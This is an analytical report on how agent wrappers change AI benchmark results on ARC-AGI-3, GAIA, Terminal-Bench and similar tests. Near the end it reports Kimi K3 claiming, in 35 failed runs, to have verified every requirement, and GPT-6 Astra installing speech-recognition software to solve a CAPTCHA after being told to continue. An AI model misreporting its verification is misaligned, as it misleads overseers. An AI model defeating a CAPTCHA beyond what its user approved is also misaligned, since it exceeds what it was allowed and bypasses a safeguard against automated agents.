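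In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. To reproduce a target in the corner, the player has to turn the container the right way before dipping it. Models often noticed what a single key did without working out the rule. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%.

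The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a person needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model completes it in a actions, the level is worth

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more, with the fifth weighted five times as heavily as the first. No game can contribute more than 100%. In a six-level game, a model that matches the baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48%. If it had taken twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would have scored 12%.

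Most people would score below 100%. ARC Prize included a game if at least two of its ten testers completed every level, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

The score counts only actions in the game. Between moves, a model may reason, call tools or test plans for as long as its wrapper allows. Two systems with the same score can therefore have used very different amounts of computation.

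Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 hidden for testing models over the internet (the semi-private set) and another 55 for its competition. It made the hidden games harder and gave them different mechanics so that practice on the public games would help less.

### The Standard harness

ARC Prize's like-for-like scores come from a minimal program that it now calls the Standard harness. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with an action. The program provides no tools, but it carries the model's whole visible reply forward to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes.

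The program also discarded information that most commercial wrappers keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the program deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking that led to them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the program also dropped the oldest turns.

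Another restriction is that a run ends once the model has used five times as many actions on a level as a human. ARC Prize argues that this hardly affects scores, because a level completed at that pace would earn only 4%. But ending the run also prevents the model from attempting the later levels, which carry the most weight.

The official figures measure models in a very restrictive wrapper, although *ARC-AGI-3* describes the testing as using no harness. The testing program chooses what to carry into the next prompt, which makes it a wrapper.

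### Claude Opus 5 in four wrappers

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.16% on the hidden games in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize tested it at High reasoning effort and didn't have time to test the Max setting.

Other groups then reported near-perfect scores with the same model. NVIDIA put it inside AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), a wrapper built for long engineering jobs such as speeding up programs for graphics chips. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a wrapper that shows the model pictures of the game and lets it look back at earlier ones. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a wrapper made with the Strands toolkit for building agents.

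In their announcements, NVIDIA and Strands both compared their results with the 30% figure, although their own scores come from the public games. Han and colleagues calculated from ARC Prize's published results for each game that Opus 5 scored 40.68% on the public games in the Standard harness. The gap on the same games is therefore about 59 points, not 70.

| Wrapper around Opus 5 | Games | Score | Actions |
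|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Hidden | 30.16% | Not given |
| Standard harness | Public | 40.68% | Not given |
| Strands | Public | 99.95% | Not given |
| VISTA | Public | 100.00% | 7,302 |
| AVO | Public | 100.00% | 6,624 |

AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games. NVIDIA gives VISTA's total as 7,542 actions, which would mean AVO used 12% fewer. But the game-by-game figures in the VISTA paper add up to 7,302, which makes the difference 9%.

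A gap of 59 points is too large to be luck, but the runs differed in more than wrapper design. VISTA ran Opus 5 at extra-high reasoning effort, while the official test used high, and it allowed up to 2,000 actions per game. The public games could also have influenced the wrappers' design. Han and colleagues tested each component of VISTA on those games. NVIDIA then used parts of VISTA's interface in AVO, so AVO wasn't a wholly independent test, even though NVIDIA had built its core for another purpose.

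Opus 5 came out after the public games, and Han and colleagues can't rule out that it saw them in training. Seeing them would have helped the model in the Standard harness too, so it doesn't easily explain the gap.

Code execution is another difference. The Strands wrapper gave Opus 5 a shell and Python, and the model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. With code, a model can build a simulator of a game, try out moves there without affecting its score, and submit only the ones that work. Code execution can't be the whole explanation, because VISTA switched it off and still scored 100%. VISTA did provide other tools for enlarging part of a picture and reading the exact colour of a cell.

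### The contribution of each part

AVO has three main parts. Its persistent memory carries earlier attempts, results and reasoning into later calls. A supervisor watches for stagnation or repeated failures and redirects the main agent. This supervisor is a more developed version of the check for repetition that Herd proposed. In the tool loop, the agent forms a hypothesis, acts, observes the result and revises its view.

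NVIDIA did not test these parts separately. It states that the comparison with VISTA isn't a controlled ablation, that the experiment doesn't isolate the memory's contribution, and that the 30% and 100% figures don't measure how much AVO adds. VISTA reached the same perfect score with the same model and no supervisor, so a supervisor wasn't necessary for that score, though it could still account for some of the saving in actions.

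Han and colleagues did take their own wrapper apart, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They started near the official setup and added one group of changes at a time:

| Setup with GPT-5.6 Sol | Public score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness, as ARC Prize reported it | 13.33% |
| Pictures replace text grids | 47.32% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66% |
| One continuous conversation, summarised when it gets too long | 65.82% |
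| Two files of notes, with instructions to build and revise a model of the game | 70.05% |
| Every past picture stored, with a tool for looking back at them | 94.10% |
| Exact colours of chosen cells | 99.00% |

The first step looks like the largest, but it is the hardest to interpret. Han and colleagues reached the model through a different interface from ARC Prize's, so the 34 points may not all come from the pictures. When they put text grids back into the finished wrapper, performance was about the same, and AVO got its perfect score from text alone. Pictures probably helped early on because they use fewer tokens. A grid takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 300 as an image, so a wrapper that discards old turns when it runs out of room can keep more of them.

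The other setups all used the same interface. Those that let the model keep or recover information about the game (the continuous conversation, the notes and the stored pictures) raised the score by 42 points in total. Most of that came from the stored pictures, which, unlike a summary, let the model go back for a detail that hadn't seemed important at the time. After the board reset in one game, the model retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map.

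The size of each step depends on the order in which components are added, since a later one can only fix what the earlier ones missed. The steps also don't isolate executive function, because the instructions to keep revising a model of the game were added together with the notes.

Scores still depended on the model. In the complete VISTA wrapper, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash scored 66.93%, far below Sol and Opus 5. VISTA also helped outside ARC-AGI-3, raising Sol's accuracy from 41.0% to 63.2% on 39 picture puzzles about mazes and tangled lines. These puzzles involve no history, so that gain came from closer inspection, not memory.

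### A complete log and the code to search it

Strands followed the design of an earlier wrapper, described in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which provides a cleaner test of memory. The earlier wrapper appends every board, action and result to a text file, without filtering for importance. The model searches the file with ordinary programming tools, for instance to find every moment when the score changed.

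Their baseline was the same coding agent with the same tools but no log. It could still write its own notes. With a limit of 500 actions per game, the log raised the average public score by between 15.7 and 21.0 points on each of three models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Fox and colleagues also removed tools from the version with the log:

| GPT-5.5 with | Public score |
|---|---|
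| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| The log, and permission to read files | 23.1% |
| Text search as well | 27.2% |
| Python as well | 38.3% |
| Tools for writing and editing files as well | 41.2% |

The model did no better with a log it could only read than with a full set of tools and no log. The large gain came when it had both the log and the code to analyse it. Herd predicted this kind of interaction between the parts of a wrapper, but confirming it would require testing a version with neither the log nor the tools, which Fox and colleagues didn't report.

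The model's own notes contributed little when it also had the log. Clearing its working files after every call lowered the score by half a point with the log and by about four points without it.

The log helped most in games whose rules can't be worked out from the current board. In m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. The model wrote a simulator and ran a breadth-first search over the positions of both blocks, finding routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% on all five runs, while the baseline averaged 34.2%. The model chose this search procedure without being told to build a simulator, whereas a programmer had supplied the same procedure in the route-finding proof.

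Luck had a large effect. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs, but counting only the best of the five for each game gave 60.1%. The action limit also affected scores. Fable 5 averaged 94.6% when each game allowed 2,000 actions, and the 25 games cost about $1,500.

Fox and colleagues also tried the log on NetHack, a dungeon game that ends when the character dies. The agent played five games in a row in the same dungeon and kept its log between them. GPT-5.6's best result over the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The advantage was modest in the first game and grew in later ones, which suggests that the log helped the agent learn from earlier games as well as keep track of the current one.

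### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's July 2026 study changed much less. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones, which surprised OpenAI because the model had finished much longer commercial games. OpenAI's staff examined the runs and found that the model was working out each game from scratch on every turn.

They rebuilt the test with two settings OpenAI uses in its own products. With retained reasoning, the model's private thinking stays in its context from one action to the next. With compaction, the software summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary instead of deleting the oldest turns. The public score nearly tripled to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each action because it could continue an earlier plan.

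OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so the contribution of each setting is unknown. It also has an interest in a higher score. But the explanation is consistent with the fall in tokens, and Han and colleagues found a 14-point gain from a similar change, which was to use a continuous conversation with summaries.

Both settings give the model memory of the task, and neither adds planning or criticism. They also restore conditions that OpenAI's models had in training. The gain is therefore better evidence that a poor wrapper can hide a model's ability than that a good wrapper can create a new one.

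### GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two wrappers. One was the Standard harness. The other, the Provider Adapter harness, retains reasoning and compacts long conversations, much like OpenAI's version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private set at six levels of reasoning effort, with the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

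| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

This comparison avoids most of the problems with the Opus 5 results. The same organisation ran both tests on the same hidden games, and neither wrapper contains strategies for playing them. Extra spending can't explain the gain, because the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level of effort.

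As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. More reasoning on each turn did not make up for losing the reasoning from earlier turns.

Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with reasoning switched off as it did at low reasoning effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into the private reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

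At maximum effort, the adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points out of a possible 37. Moving from Sol to Astra made a larger difference, 55 points in the Standard harness. The figures that circulated after Astra's launch combined the two effects by comparing Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that it published that comparison without the caveat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% as evidence that the model had reached the top of the benchmark.

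### The argument over the official score

ARC Prize restricts its official test for several reasons. It wants to measure how well a model copes with something new, and a person who knows the games can build part of the solution into the wrapper. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It therefore never counts public scores on its official leaderboard. A shared interface also makes results from different companies easier to compare. Finally, ARC Prize believes that a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

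It also reports an early experiment on whether wrappers transfer to other games. Researchers built wrappers with access to only three public games, and ARC Prize then tried these wrappers on the rest. On a variant of the game TR87, a wrapper from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the wrapper. ARC Prize concluded that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

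The two published examples don't support a conclusion that strong. The jump to 97.1% on TR87 is a case of successful transfer, since TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had seen. The failure on BP35 may have been due as much to the model as to the wrapper. Opus 5 later scored 100% on BP35 in VISTA, although the game was public by then.

OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation, and that evaluators should use the settings people use in practice. On this view, a test that discards a model's reasoning imposes a handicap that its users never face. NVIDIA makes the related point that testing a model isn't the same as testing an agent.

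Both sides have a good case because they want to measure different things. The Standard harness measures how well a model can keep useful notes under a common set of rules, but its score is a poor guide to what the model can do in a product. ARC Prize has since accepted part of the criticism. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now defines both harnesses, and the foundation plans to report clearly labeled results from each.

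This change doesn't cover wrappers that come from anyone other than the model's developer. ARC Prize lists those on a separate community leaderboard, with self-reported scores that it doesn't normally verify. It did watch Astra play in PRO-LONG, where the model wrote a maze solver, a combat solver and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. But ARC Prize presents these runs as illustrations and gives no score for them.

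As of early October 2026, AVO, VISTA and Strands appear to have published results only for the public games. The Provider Adapter shows that better memory can help a strong model on games its developers haven't seen, but this doesn't establish how Opus 5 would do on the hidden set in any of the three outside wrappers. In the Standard harness, Opus 5 scored about a quarter lower on the hidden games than on the public ones.

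## Controlled comparisons across models and tasks

ARC-AGI-3 suits wrappers well because a model has to remember what it has learned about each game. Most work depends less on that kind of memory. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 ran the same models in different wrappers on more ordinary tasks, such as research questions, programming and office work. Their estimates of the wrapper's effect range from almost none to larger than the effect of changing the model.

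### Five components in every combination

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested five components, switching each one on and off in every combination. Each component is a short block of text in the model's instructions:

- Planning prompts the model to work out what information it needs before each action.
- Tool use describes commands for searching, for looking up a word and for submitting the answer.
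- Memory prompts the model to keep track of confirmed facts and missing ones.
- Structured reasoning sets out each step as evidence, gaps, reasoning and next step.
- Reflection prompts the model, after each result, to judge whether it is closer to the answer.

(The paper's abstract lists "retrieval" where its methods and results have structured reasoning.)

Liu tested all 32 combinations of the five components on 100 HotpotQA questions, using Llama-3.1-8B and a compressed version of the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Each model had at most four steps per question and 256 tokens per step. The F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 1.

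The 8B model averaged 0.20 with the tool instructions and 0.04 without them. Part of this difference is an artefact, because only the tool instructions explain how to submit an answer. The 16 combinations that include them are therefore the informative ones.

With the 8B model, tools alone scored 0.284, higher than any larger combination, and all five components together scored 0.210. Liu repeated the most important combinations ten times. Tools alone then averaged 0.233 and the full set 0.177, and tools alone scored higher in eight of the ten runs. Of the ten larger combinations in these repeats, six did significantly worse than tools alone and four showed no statistically significant difference.

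The pattern reversed with the 70B model. Tools alone scored 0.369, and 14 of the 15 larger combinations did better. Tools with reflection had the highest score, 0.441, and adding structured reasoning to that pair left the score unchanged. The full set scored only 0.372.

Averaging Liu's published scores over the 16 combinations with tools gives the typical effect of each other component, shown here in hundredths of F1.

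| Component added | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| Memory | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Structured reasoning | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Reflection | +0.8 | +2.3 |

These effects are small, and each combination's score comes from one run of 100 questions. Even so, planning also hurt performance on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The 8B model solved 22% with tools alone and 43% with structured reasoning and reflection added. Adding memory to those three left the score at 42%, and adding planning as well cut it to 24%. Four short steps may be too few for a plan to help much, and Liu acknowledges that planning and memory could have different effects on longer tasks.

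Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model Liu tested, hardly responded to the components. Its scores on eight combinations all fell between 0.395 and 0.398. (Liu also reports that memory cost it 5%, which can't be true if all the scores lie in that range.)

Liu's main conclusion is that in every setting some smaller combination matched or beat the full set. This is weak evidence that the components interfere with each other, because where Liu ran all 32 combinations, noise would nearly always put at least one of the other 31 above the full set, even if the components did nothing. The ten repeated runs are better evidence, but Liu chose the tools-only combination for this comparison after it had scored highest in the first run. Without that run, the difference is only just significant (p = 0.046).

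The experiment also offers little support for Herd's claim that the functions strengthen one another. Overall, a formula that added up the five separate effects predicted left-out combinations better than one with an extra term for every pair. The one hint of strengthening was that structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the 8B model's score by about 0.07 when added separately to tools, but by only 0.01 when added together. Liu treats this exception as exploratory.

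The wording of the blocks mattered about as much as the choice of blocks. When Liu paraphrased the blocks, tools alone still beat the full set in all three versions, but the ranking of the combinations changed greatly. For tools with planning, the best order of blocks scored 62% higher than the worst.

### Three wrappers and five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, wrote down four predictions before collecting any data. The experiment used 139 questions from Levels 1 and 2 of GAIA, with three attempts at each, and three wrappers:

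- ReAct alternates reasoning and actions in a single loop.
- Planner-actor-rater has one role split up the task, another carry out the parts with tools, and a third review progress and call for revisions.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a complete plan without tools, then gives the plan to a fresh call that carries it out.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| On Level 1, changing the wrapper moves at least one model's score by 10 points or more | Correct: Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 23 points |
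| More capable models depend less on the wrapper | Wrong on Level 2, where the largest gap belonged to Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Planner-actor-rater beats ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1 | Largely correct for the Claude models, but not clearly for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 |
| Planning first helps most when a question comes with a file | Wrong: one of ten tests supported it, and that result disappeared after a correction for faulty runs |

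The largest difference was 28 points, on Level 2, where Opus scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater. These scores exclude runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, which mostly affected the two more structured wrappers. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The better estimate may lie between the two, because the fault arose when a model fetched web pages, and excluding those runs could also exclude some of the harder questions.

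The structured wrappers did better than ReAct even though they made fewer tool calls and wrote less text. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, planner-actor-rater about nine and planner-then-executor about six. When a tool call failed partway through, ReAct still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor.

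Starace intended to give all three wrappers the same tools, but ReAct ended up with a browser that it operated page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools.

The two structured wrappers used the same tools, and the better design depended on the model. On Level 2, Gemini scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater. On Level 1, Haiku scored 22.6% with planner-then-executor, about 20 points lower than with the rater. The quality of a fixed plan probably depends on the model that writes it, and Haiku's executor had no rater to make it try again.

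Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, although the original plan was to leave it on. This probably favoured the structured wrappers, because a model that can't reason privately before it acts has more to gain from being prompted to plan. The answers to these GAIA questions are also public, and Starace didn't run the planned test on questions whose answers are hidden.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

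Kapoor and colleagues covered many more kinds of task in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On two of its benchmarks, they compared a general-purpose wrapper with one built for that benchmark. The specialist wrapper was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small set of software issues. The general-purpose wrapper was usually cheaper.

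A specialized wrapper's advantage can come from knowledge of the test. CORE-Agent's prompts, for instance, direct the model towards reproducing papers. One customer-service wrapper even contained examples from the benchmark, so Kapoor and colleagues had to discard its results.

They also compared two specialist wrappers for operating websites. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Running the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, nine times as much as with GPT-5 in SeeAct, although their scores were only two points apart. Both the model and the wrapper differ, so this comparison can't show which one raised the cost.

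Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), using 18 models. They plotted accuracy against cost for each wrapper and found cases where a specialist wrapper matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold per year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of progress.

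That extreme case compares the cheapest way to reach a score in each wrapper, which may use different models. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, it also depends on the baseline. Their baseline wrapper performs every action by writing Python code, and a less costly general wrapper would have made the specialized wrappers' advantage look smaller.

Changing the wrapper also changed how the models ranked. On GAIA, two models picked at random had a 58% chance of keeping the same order in both wrappers, only slightly above the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated. On CORE-Bench Hard, models that ranked higher in CORE-Agent tended to rank lower in Claude Code.

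### Claude Code and Codex against plainer loops

If elaborate wrappers make a model more capable, the effect should appear with commercial wrappers like Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. In February 2026, METR tested this using its time horizon measure. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

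METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own wrapper. Before every action, Triframe prompts an advisor for a strategy, generates several possible actions and has raters choose one. METR then recalculated each pair of horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably no better, though the difference isn't statistically significant.

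The commercial wrappers' extra features sometimes hindered the models. Claude Code prompts the model to keep a to-do list, and in one run Opus completed a four-step plan, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though there was no user.

METR checked whether the token budget was too small for Claude Code, but quadrupling it barely changed the horizon. Another concern is that METR tested both products without a person involved, whereas people normally check and correct the work as it proceeds. METR's result suggests that the work put into the commercial wrappers had added little on these tasks, which agrees with the minimal-wrapper objection, at least for these two models. It doesn't show that wrappers in general add nothing, because ReAct, the wrapper used for comparison, already supplies tools and a record of earlier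 steps.

### Wrappers that help one model and hurt another

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in each of four wrappers on three benchmarks. They also tested Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, for 66 configurations in total. The results on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 were the most uneven:

| Core model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen |
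|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 10% | 6% | 8% |

Claude scored 27 points lower in Pi than in OpenHands, while GPT scored 11 points higher. Claude led GPT by 8 points in OpenHands but trailed it by 30 in Pi. GPT's gain is only seven tasks from one run in each wrapper, so it could be luck, but Claude's loss of 17 tasks is hard to explain that way.

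The records of individual runs suggest mundane causes. Pi's shell sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can use up the rest of the run. GPT set its own limits on more than half of its shell calls. On one image-editing task, Kimi K3 started the image editor in both Pi and openJiuwen with a script that never closed it. In Pi, the call never returned, and the run ended at the deadline without a result. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned an error, and Kimi then identified the cause and completed the task.

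OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This rule, a version of the loop detector that Herd wanted, ended 55 runs across the three benchmarks. In 48 of them, Kimi had kept sending an edit command with a required part missing.

A company's own wrapper was not reliably the best one for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it by 8 points on Terminal-Bench. Codex never gave GPT its highest score. Higher costs did not reliably bring higher scores either. On Terminal-Bench, GPT cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored 8 points lower.

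*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 67 office tasks in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores varied by no more than 0.009 across four wrappers. Each score is the best of three runs, so it somewhat overstates typical performance.

### Why two studies disagree about models and wrappers

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that wrappers explain more of the variation in performance than models do. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite. They repaired a popular set of software tasks, then ran three open-weight models in three wrappers on the 642 tasks that remained.

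| Core model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

One analysis attributes 32% of the variance to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the wrapper. Another 0.4% comes from particular pairings of model and wrapper, and the remaining 65% from differences between runs on the same task.

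These percentages are shares of the variance in whether a single attempt passes or fails, and even a large difference between wrappers explains little of it. Suppose one wrapper solves 40% of tasks and another solves 60%. The variance of a single result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance between the two wrappers' averages is 0.1² = 0.01, so the 20-point difference accounts for only 4% of the variance. Variance from the task and from chance in each run doesn't help explain why agents have different scores. When it is excluded from Dan and colleagues' data, the remaining variance is about 80% from the model, 9% from the wrapper and 11% from the pairing of the two.

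The differences look even smaller when scores are high. Inkling's rise from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode is a gain of 0.72 in log-odds. The same gain would take a model from 30% to about 47%. Gundlach and colleagues analysed log-odds, while Dan and colleagues analysed passes and failures.

The two studies also treat cost differently. Gundlach and colleagues first predicted each score from its price and benchmark, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the wrappers to this prediction improved it more than adding the models did. A wrapper that reaches the same score for less money therefore counts as an improvement in their analysis, but not in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Yet for Kimi, one of the models in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the wrappers differed most in cost: it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. Holding price fixed also tends to hide the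 contribution of models, because better models often cost more.

The reanalysis also favours wrappers because most of those on the leaderboard ran on only one benchmark, so a wrapper's estimate has to fit only that benchmark. A model's estimate has to fit all the benchmarks, even if the model is good at programming and poor at browsing. Claude Code appears with Claude models, so its estimate may include some of their strength.

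The comparisons also use different kinds of wrappers. The leaderboard mostly compares specialized wrappers with one general wrapper, and their tools often differ. The three coding wrappers are more alike. One of them, mini-swe-agent, has only a command line. The other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files, but a model can do all of that from a command line.

Tasks matter at least as much as any of these factors. The same calculation works for any study that publishes a full grid of scores. The last column of the table below shows the variation that the average effects of model and wrapper don't explain, so it includes chance as well as real effects of pairing a particular model with a particular wrapper.

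| Benchmark | Grid | Model | Wrapper | Pairing and luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 (command line) | 5 models, 4 wrappers | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (software) | 3 models, 3 wrappers | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| PolyWorkBench (multilingual office work) | 8 models, 4 wrappers | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 5 models, 4 wrappers | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| ALE-CLI (professional work) | 5 models, 4 wrappers | 33% | 36% | 31% |

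Li and colleagues tested the same 20 pairings of model and wrapper on Terminal-Bench 4, TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI. On Terminal-Bench, the models' averages ranged from 7% to 54%, so the choice of model accounts for nearly all the variation in scores. On TUA-Bench, the averages ranged only from 57% to 64%, and the wrapper mattered almost as much as the model. The wrapper will therefore tend to look more important in a study of closely matched models than in a study of very unequal ones.

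Terminal-Bench also shows that a small average can be misleading. The wrapper accounts for 2% there because a change that hurts one model helps another, yet the choice of wrapper moved Claude's score by 27 points. Although the average is useful for building a leaderboard, someone using one model for one job needs the result for that pairing.

### Which comparisons isolate self-prompting

Liu's study comes closest to isolating self-prompting, because it changes only the instructions and keeps the tools, model and number of steps the same. But its memory component has no store outside the prompt, its reflection component is not a separate critic, and its four steps are far too few for the kind of job Herd had in mind. The comparison of Starace's two structured wrappers is the best test of loop design on longer tasks, since both have the same tools. However, neither wrapper is a plain loop,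 so the comparison shows that the design matters but doesn't measure how much self-prompting adds in total.

The rest of these studies compare whole software packages. Claude Code and OpenHands differ in their tools, time limits, prompts, error messages and handling of long conversations, and any of these could cause a difference in score. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of the components.

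Records of the packages' runs provide some further evidence. Dan and colleagues found that, with the model and wrapper held constant, the odds of solving a task roughly doubled when the model ran tests after its last edit. Kapoor and colleagues also found that agents succeeded more often when they checked their results. These are correlations, and a model that understands a problem well may be more likely to test its solution. The models also used tools for these checks, and a wrapper may or may not have prompted them to do so.

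Li and colleagues examined whether the model or the wrapper started each repair. In ten matched pairs of runs, the model responded to 180 of 192 signs of failure without any special prompt from the wrapper. The wrapper's main contribution was to return the error in a form the model could use.

Their study also includes a direct case of self-prompting, in which openJiuwen prompts the model to recheck every requirement before a run ends. Kimi received this prompt on 54 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but the prompt didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs that Li and colleagues read. Of Kimi's 45 failed runs, 35 ended with a final report, and in all 35 Kimi claimed to have verified every requirement. In one run, Kimi had to reproduce the video output of a game console exactly. It compared two different frames, took the match as proof, and repeated the faulty comparison when prompted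 to check again.

A different prompt changed the result on one task. GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, and in three wrappers it stopped and asked the user to complete it. openJiuwen replied with a standard message telling the model to continue the original task. The model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and finished the task. openJiuwen sent this message on nine of GPT's 120 TUA-Bench tasks, and this was the only one where the message produced a success after both Pi and DeepSeek Harness had failed. The message raised the score, but the user may have preferred that the model stop and ask.

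## Whether the gains last as models improve

As core models improve, a wrapper's gain could shrink because the models learn to do the wrapper's work themselves. The gain could also stay about the same with each new model, or it could compound, with better models building better wrappers that help build still better models. A test of one model on one set of tasks can't show which of these is happening, so researchers need to compare weaker and stronger models in the same wrappers and repeat the comparison on harder tasks.

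### Training that does the wrapper's work

In April 2023, models usually started answering at once, so a script had to prompt them to plan or to check a result. Reasoning models do much of this within a single call. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. The model writes many chains of thought for a problem whose answer a program can check.
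2. The program rewards the chains that end in the right answer.
3. Training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded chains more probable and the others less so.
4. The process repeats over a very large number of problems.

Suppose a model is being trained to make 24 from 7, 7, 8 and 11. In one attempt, it adds 8 and 11 to get 19, then guesses. In another, it also starts with 19, but it tries the two sevens, finds that nothing works, and goes back to find 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Only the second attempt earns a reward, so the model becomes slightly more likely to check and backtrack. Nobody has to write a prompt about planning or checking, because training reinforces these habits whenever they lead to more right answers.

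This training was cheap at first. Epoch AI's *the promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on a model's initial training. Developers have since extended the method to whole agents. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe training in interactive environments that moves tool use, checking and error recovery into the model's weights. They expect this to change how work is divided between model and wrapper, but they don't expect the wrapper to disappear.

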